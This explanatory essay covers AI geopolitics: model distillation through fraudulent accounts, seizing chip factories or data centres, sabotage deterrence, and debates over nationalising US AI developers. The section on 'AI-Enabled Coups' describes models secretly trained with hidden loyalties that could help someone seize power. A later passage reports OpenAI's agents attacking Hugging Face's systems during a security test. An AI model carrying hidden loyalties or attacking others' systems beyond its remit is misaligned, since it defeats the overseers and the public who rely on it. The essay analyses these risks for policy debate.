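Copiers can distill a model by collecting its answers through customer accounts, without breaking into the developer's systems. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of doing this in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (TechRadar's *We will be taking action to protect American innovation*). In his memo, he described tens of thousands of proxy accounts but acknowledged that distillation also has legitimate uses, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*.

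In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek and Alibaba among the companies responsible. They claimed that distillation was "the critical core" of these companies' model development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek that month.

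China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called them a "deliberate attack on China's development", and its foreign ministry said the country's progress reflected its own scientific strength. CNN asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment but reported no reply in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

Anthropic's figures support the charge of large-scale copying, but not all of the agencies' claim. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese developers had with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When it first made the accusation in February, it attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, which is a guess, the total would be 32 billion tokens, compared with the six trillion used to train Olmo 3, a fairly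 small model.

So most of what a distilled model learns must come from elsewhere. But a small amount of good material can matter a lot in post-training, especially if it shows how a stronger model reasons through hard problems. Transformer points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own ideas.

It is also unclear how far the Chinese state is involved. The published evidence concerns companies with obvious commercial motives, though the state could still benefit because it can use the models those companies build. American developers can block suspicious accounts and hide their models' reasoning, but they can't sell answers to millions of people and ensure that nobody trains a model on those answers.

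### Seizing Taiwan's chip factories

China claims Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. An invasion could give China control of the factories, but keeping them running would be much harder. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because the factories depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

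The most advanced chip production lines use lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and they need its spare parts, software and technicians. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Neither company has explained publicly how this would work, so outsiders cannot judge whether a skilled engineer could reverse it. Even if nobody disabled the machines, they would gradually break down once ASML stopped servicing them.

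Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to make chips, and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. An AI processor also needs a design, usually from an American company such as Nvidia, and memory, mostly from South Korea. TSMC's engineers know how to adjust thousands of production steps so that enough chips on each wafer work. Some would flee or refuse to help, and those who stayed would have to work without their usual suppliers.

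China would still gain a stock of finished chips, and its engineers could study the machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine with help from former ASML engineers, though the machine had not yet produced working chips. Captured machines might speed up that project. China could probably also restart some older production lines, because its own factories already use similar equipment. It would need years to turn these gains into a supply of frontier AI chips.

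A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would immediately deny other countries the chips made there. TSMC's factory in Arizona makes some advanced chips, but far fewer than its factories in Taiwan, so American developers would have trouble expanding their data centres. China would lose less, because export controls already restrict its access to the best chips. An invasion could therefore narrow America's lead in compute even if China never got the factories working.

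*Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, applied the same reasoning to deterrence and suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded. But the threat would do little to deter China if it cared more about Taiwan itself, or about hurting the United States, than about the factories.

### Seizing a data centre

A captured data centre would be more useful at first, because its chips are finished and can run almost any model. The host country's government is usually best placed to seize one, since it already controls the land and the power supply. American companies have been building large sites in the Gulf states, for example. China would have to fight its way to a data centre abroad and then keep it supplied or ship the equipment home.

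The owner could cut the network connection, revoke passwords and try to delete the data. If it failed to delete the weights in time, the captor might recover them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the security features of commercial AI chips are not designed to resist an attacker who physically possesses the chips. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping their best models out of vulnerable countries.

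A state that seized 100,000 advanced chips, as many as in one of the EU's planned gigafactories, could also try to train its own large models. It would need engineers who could run such a cluster and a supply of spare parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and many came from faulty chips or memory. A cluster six times the size would fail far more often. Nvidia would not send replacements, so the state would have to take parts from other machines in the building, and the cluster would shrink.

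### Two captures that worked

States have sometimes learned a lot from captured technology. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union kept them, and in 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. His engineers took one apart and measured every piece, flew another to train crews and test its performance, and kept the third for reference.

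Copying the American bomber was difficult even with complete aircraft to work from. American aluminium sheet came in thicknesses measured in fractions of an inch, while Soviet factories worked in millimetres, so the engineers had to recalculate the strength of many parts. They fitted a Soviet engine instead of copying the American one. The resulting bomber, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories built more than 800. But the United States flew a new jet bomber, the B-47, in December 1947.

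The Soviet Union succeeded in copying a captured bomber because it already had experienced designers, an engine industry and hundreds of factories that Stalin could order to help. The work also taught its industry methods that it used in later aircraft. Unlike a bomber, a stolen AI model can be copied for almost nothing, but taking it apart reveals much less about how to make another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, however, that weights can reveal some of the developer's methods.

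After the Second World War, the victors also took German scientists. The United States recruited about 1,600 specialists through a programme called Paperclip. Wernher von Braun's rocket team came with parts for dozens of V-2 missiles and a large archive of documents. The team stayed together, developed missiles for the US Army and later led the design of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon.

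The Soviet Union used more force. On 22 October 1946 its soldiers and police took more than 2,000 German specialists and their families to the Soviet Union. The rocket engineers explained the V-2 and helped the Soviets copy it, but they had little access to the main Soviet missile programme, and most went home in the early 1950s. Forced work could still produce new technology. German and Austrian scientists in Soviet custody developed an efficient centrifuge for enriching uranium. The Soviet Union could not keep that knowledge to itself, because one of the scientists, Gernot Zippe, went home in 1956 and rebuilt the centrifuge from memory at an American university.

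Both countries gained most where they had the industry to use what the scientists knew. They also had unusually strong bargaining power over people from a defeated and ruined country. Frontier AI researchers have well-paid jobs elsewhere, so a foreign state would usually have to hire them rather than capture them. The closest modern equivalent is CXMT's recruitment of Korean engineers.

### Denying AI to a rival

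A state that cannot take frontier AI may still be able to stop a rival from using it. This is easier because drones can wreck a data centre that nobody could capture intact. Early on 1 March 2026, during the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. Guards and fences at such sites keep out intruders but don't protect against missiles or drones.

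Amazon reported progress with repairs within days, but in September it said it could not restart several of the sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Some customers permanently lost data (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) presents the long outage as a test of the Gulf states' plans to become a centre for AI.

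Iran gained no chips or models from the drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Middle East. The strikes were also not clearly an attack on AI, because the sites provided ordinary cloud services and there are no reports that anyone trained frontier models there. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Iran had deliberately targeted Amazon's buildings.

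A year earlier, three Americans had proposed using threats of this kind to keep the peace. They were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that no great power would allow a rival to build AI far more capable than people. A rival that controlled such AI could dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control of it could cause a catastrophe for all. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded.

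Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that states can already sabotage rival AI projects well enough to deter one another. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and escalate to attacks on power supplies or data centres. To make deterrence more stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection of one another's projects.

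Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) it would have to attack first, based on a guess about what a rival's training run might produce. A dangerous run uses much the same chips and electricity as a harmless one, and if the decisive advance were a better method, satellite images would show nothing unusual. A state could therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

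Sabotage may also cause only a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer that lost a data centre would still have its researchers, its methods and probably copies of its weights elsewhere. It could spread its training across more sites or put them underground. A rival that expected this might feel pressure to attack before it happened.

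The risk of war is the most serious problem. Iran attacked data centres in countries without nuclear weapons during a war already under way. Bombing one in the United States or China in peacetime would mean attacking a nuclear power, so the threat may not be believable. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that MAIM would produce the stability its supporters expect. Covert cyberattacks are a more believable threat, but they deter less if the target doesn't know what its rival can do.

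Supporters can reply that a delay may be enough if it gives governments time to negotiate. Thiergart expects countries to become more tempted to sabotage rivals as AI takes over more AI research, because losing even a few weeks might then put a country permanently behind. That would make the threat of sabotage more frightening, but also make striking first more attractive.

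## How likely is nationalisation, and who wants it?

Most of the leading AI developers are American companies, so the United States could take them over without spies or soldiers, provided the president and Congress wanted to. Forecasts of nationalisation are hard to compare because some people use the word to mean state ownership, while others mean any arrangement in which officials direct the work.

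### Two predictions from 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials in Washington to become alarmed in 2026 or 2027 and ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AI. A few hundred leading researchers would then move to a secure site, and the government would help build a huge computing cluster.

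Aschenbrenner assumed that AI would soon automate AI research and become far more capable than people. He thought no government would leave such a decisive military technology to a start-up. He also thought that private companies could not protect their weights and methods from Chinese spies, and that decisions about using superintelligence needed a proper chain of command. But he did not think the state had to own the companies. He thought they might agree under pressure to merge their work, and end up with a relationship to the government like a large defence contractor's.

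Cheng, who predicted soft nationalisation two months later, thought consolidating the industry in one government project was legally, politically and practically unlikely. Frontier AI already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Many versions of a takeover would also have to include Nvidia, then worth about $3 trillion.

Aschenbrenner has so far been right that the government would become alarmed about AI, but wrong about how it would respond. By December 2026 officials were testing models in secret and had a task force on superintelligence, but the researchers still worked for competing companies, and Congress had funded nothing like his project. The Pentagon had even pushed one of the leading developers out of military work. His prediction has two years left, but it would come true only with a sharp change of course.

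Cheng's predictions have held up better, although he expected officials to avoid holding back American AI research unless China agreed to similar limits. The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic was an exception, but *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that it was brief and ended after informal negotiations.

The Cairo Review expects the United States to move in stages. The government would first demand information about models, then set conditions on training and release, and then bring developers into classified work and give itself priority. It would take over a company only if these steps failed or a crisis intervened. The magazine sees an early sign of contingency planning in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent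 AI. The Cairo Review, Aschenbrenner and Cheng give no probability for a takeover, so their forecasts are hard to score.

### The case for public ownership

Some of the early support came from people who feared losing control of AI. In 2023 Charles Jennings, who had run an AI company, called for the United States to "nationalize key parts of AI" in an article available on Portside. He worried that AI systems making their own decisions could disrupt power, food supplies and finance. He also thought AI could bring huge benefits if politicians could direct it towards the public interest.

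Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders are more concerned about commercial incentives. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they point out that both companies' founders distrusted corporate AI and promised to do better, but then gave in to the same market pressures. They argue that a public owner could align the models with democratic values instead of profit, and cite America's long history of supporting technology for the public good, from space to telecommunications.

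Their condition that the markets first reject the companies would make a takeover much cheaper. If Anthropic lost nine-tenths of its value after its first day of trading, it would be worth $130 billion, about an eighth of the Senate's defence bill for 2027. But a company in that much trouble might already have lost many of its best researchers.

Schneier and Sanders don't support every form of public ownership. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they agree with Senator Bernie Sanders that the concentration of power among "tech oligarchs" is AI's most urgent risk, but they disagree with his plan for the public to take half of the AI companies' shares.

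### The case against

Adam Thierer opposes government ownership of AI companies, whether outright or partial. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that both rest on the idea that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He expects public control to bring lengthy reviews and licences, which established companies can survive more easily than new ones. He thinks the industry would eventually become a regulated monopoly, and that regulatory capture would follow, with companies influencing the officials who oversee them. He would rather address concerns about safety or inequality through general regulations and broad taxes.

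Much of what Thierer fears can happen without nationalisation. The administration already reviews new models in secret, which gives companies good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials. His argument therefore counts against any discretionary government power, but is less useful for judging whether public ownership would be worse than the current system.

Opposition to public ownership crosses party lines. Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation in June, as Trump was warming to government stakes. Mike Masnick, a critic of Trump, particularly distrusts the president's version. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), he describes OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 per cent stake as a way to avoid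 political attacks and asks how the money would reach the public.

### What the companies want

Altman said in March 2026 that he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory". The technology journalist Casey Newton, also quoted by Futurism, thought Altman did not want a takeover at that point and hoped a deal with the Pentagon would relieve the pressure on the whole industry.

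Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology executives that they were inviting nationalisation. He argued that the public would not tolerate an industry that took away office jobs and refused to help the military. By June he thought "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", according to Fortune (2026). Palantir sells to the military, so Karp has a commercial interest in persuading other companies to cooperate with the armed forces.

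Amodei has called it "very strange" that a private company is building this technology. Rupar (2026) quotes him as saying that the government and the public need "a stake", which he gave as the reason Anthropic has supported regulation. He seems to have meant a say in decisions more than ownership of shares. In June he had asked for mandatory testing of advanced models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

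Amodei went into more detail on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits; outside evaluators with the same access as employees; limits on using AI to build its successors; and a slower pace for frontier AI as a whole. Public agencies or licensed private testers could block a model's training as well as its release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Control over training matters because a developer can use a model internally to build the next one long before it sells the model.

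Amodei rejects a pause, however, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Under his plan, companies would keep their shares, staff and profits, and the state would get a legal veto over their most important decisions. That would greatly increase government power, but it wouldn't give officials a model to use or let them choose what a company builds.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. Diario TI points out that the proposal relies on agreement between developers, gives governments no specific role, and doesn't explain who would check that companies comply. Altman and Brockman also say competition helps prevent a concentration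 of power, which is an argument against the single government project that Altman had said might be better.

Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", because large developers can afford to comply and start-ups can't (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026)). Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August, when he told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors, for example by supporting exemptions for companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Such exemptions answer the complaint about start-ups fairly well, but a company that grew into a frontier developer would still have to meet the full requirements.

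Warnings from AI executives may also make nationalisation more likely. The Cairo Review argues that the more they compare AI to a weapon, the stronger they make the case for exceptional state control. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects comparisons between his chips and atomic bombs. He has a commercial interest in doing so, but the Cairo Review agrees with him that the comparison could push governments towards treating AI as a weapons programme.

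### Who would control a single project?

A government that ran the only frontier AI project would have a dangerous amount of power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought explain why in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who tries to seize power today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, some of whom will refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

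Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A leader could replace people in the army or the civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could secretly train a model to serve a particular person, and the hidden loyalty might survive in every copy and even in later models. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

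A single state project would make exclusive access much more likely, since nobody outside it would have a comparable model. A president could also order the project to build systems that obeyed him, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to find hidden loyalties in those systems.

The usual reply is that concentrating power in private companies is no safer. Davidson and colleagues include company executives among the people who might use AI to seize power, and a company could sell the government a model with a hidden loyalty. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that people who take Amodei's warnings seriously should stop trusting him with so much power. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company the way they can remove a president.

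However, several competing companies offer some protection that a single project lacks. Each has models that could help expose or resist another's misuse, and the government can still prosecute all of them. This protection would weaken if one company gained a long lead. The coup objection is therefore stronger against merging all developers into one project under the president than against nationalising one developer while its competitors stay private.

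Government remains a risk even if the companies stay private. Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the state's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected speech. A president could use that power to demand favours from every developer without nationalising any of them. Rules on what officials may ask for, and outside evaluators who look for hidden loyalties, would be useful under both public and private ownership.

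### Disaster, war and collapse

A disaster would probably make drastic intervention more likely, though not necessarily nationalisation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during a security test. Wiblin thinks this attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. But the main result by December was a voluntary accord.

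Wiblin expects it would take another shock at least as great to change Trump's mind or win enough votes to override him. Legislators might then stop trying to avoid inconveniencing the companies, and the public might even want the government to disrupt the companies' work. He expects the slogan to be "ban superintelligence". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders already have a bill to do that, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*. Voters who wanted to stop the research would have little reason to support a government that took it over and continued it.

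War is a clearer reason to expect state control, because the government would want the technology for itself. The Cairo Review lists military dependence on frontier models and a sudden Chinese breakthrough among the triggers for harder measures. The Iran war of 2026 did not lead to a seizure, even though the military was using Claude. A war over Taiwan would put much more pressure on the government to take control, since it would cut off most new chips. The government might then start by claiming existing computing capacity, which could give it much of what it needed without a takeover.

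The collapse of a developer is perhaps the most plausible route to actual ownership. To rescue two companies during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the US government took nearly 80 per cent of the insurer AIG and about 61 per cent of the carmaker General Motors. It had sold its shares in both by the end of 2013. Owners rarely resist a rescue as hard as a seizure, because the alternative to a rescue is usually bankruptcy.

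Fortune made a similar point about Trump's proposed stakes in June, when most of the leading AI companies were losing money. It argued that a stake in a company losing tens of billions of dollars a year would really be a bailout. Anthropic has since raised a record sum on the stock market, so a bailout looks less likely soon. It could become more likely if revenue stopped growing while the companies still had to pay for the compute they had ordered.

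### The new Congress and the president

Democrats won large majorities in November 2026, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. According to Wiblin, they will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 senators to end debate, and overriding a president's veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
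|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 250 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 250 | 40 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These numbers assume that every Democrat votes the same way. Some Republican senators, including Blackburn and Josh Hawley, have pushed for action on AI, so Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably achievable. He thinks an override would be very hard at the current level of concern, unless Congress weakens the rules so much that they do little good.

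Based on these numbers, safety legislation looks possible, but a takeover looks unlikely before the next president takes office in January 2029. Trump opposes binding limits on AI, and a Democratic Congress would be reluctant to give him control of the most powerful models. The two sides might agree more easily on public shares, which both Trump and Senator Sanders have proposed, though on very different terms.

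Congress could also put AI measures into bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that legislators were negotiating whether to include tighter chip export controls in this year's bill. Wiblin suggests using such bills to fund CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. He also wants Congress to question company staff under oath, for example about how much compute they use and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety results.

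A competent regulator would probably make nationalisation less likely, because officials could control the risks that worry them without owning the companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with rules on safety testing, transparency and competition. Without one, the government will keep improvising with laws written for other purposes. According to the Cairo Review, the particular danger for the United States is that private companies may keep too much freedom until a crisis forces the government into a rushed intervention on doubtful legal grounds.

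The Super Intelligence Force has a deadline of 12 February 2027. It could recommend making the present reviews mandatory, which would need a new law but not a takeover. A recommendation for a central government project would be a much stronger sign that Aschenbrenner was right, but Congress would have to fund it. The Force did not discuss new laws at its first meeting, so a plan based on existing powers and voluntary commitments seems more likely.

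### China

China's government could take over a developer without persuading an opposition party or an independent court. But formal nationalisation there is further off than many American analysts assume, according to the Cairo Review. The state can already steer companies through licences, purchasing and access to compute, so it gains less from owning them. It also needs the companies' engineers and customers, and a takeover could drive both away. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed that private firms have a place in China's system.

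The government's treatment of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, fits this view. In 2020 regulators stopped its share sale, which would have been the largest in history, and then made it restructure. Ma gave up control in 2023, but the company remained in private hands.

The Cairo Review describes five conditions under which Beijing might go further:

- An indispensable developer resists the state's guidance.
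- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- War or sanctions threaten China's access to compute and models.
- American developers cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on companies whose interests differ from the state's.
- Chinese developers move too much of their computing abroad, or rely on foreign capital in ways the state can't control.

Even then, the magazine expects the government to begin with tighter licensing, a stronger Communist Party presence inside companies and control over who gets chips. It expects the government to take formal ownership only if these measures fail.

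Each country's decision also affects the other's. According to the magazine, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. American analysts often describe Chinese developers as nationalised in all but name. An American takeover would confirm Beijing's suspicions and give it a reason to tighten its control over Chinese developers, even if the takeover slowed the American company.
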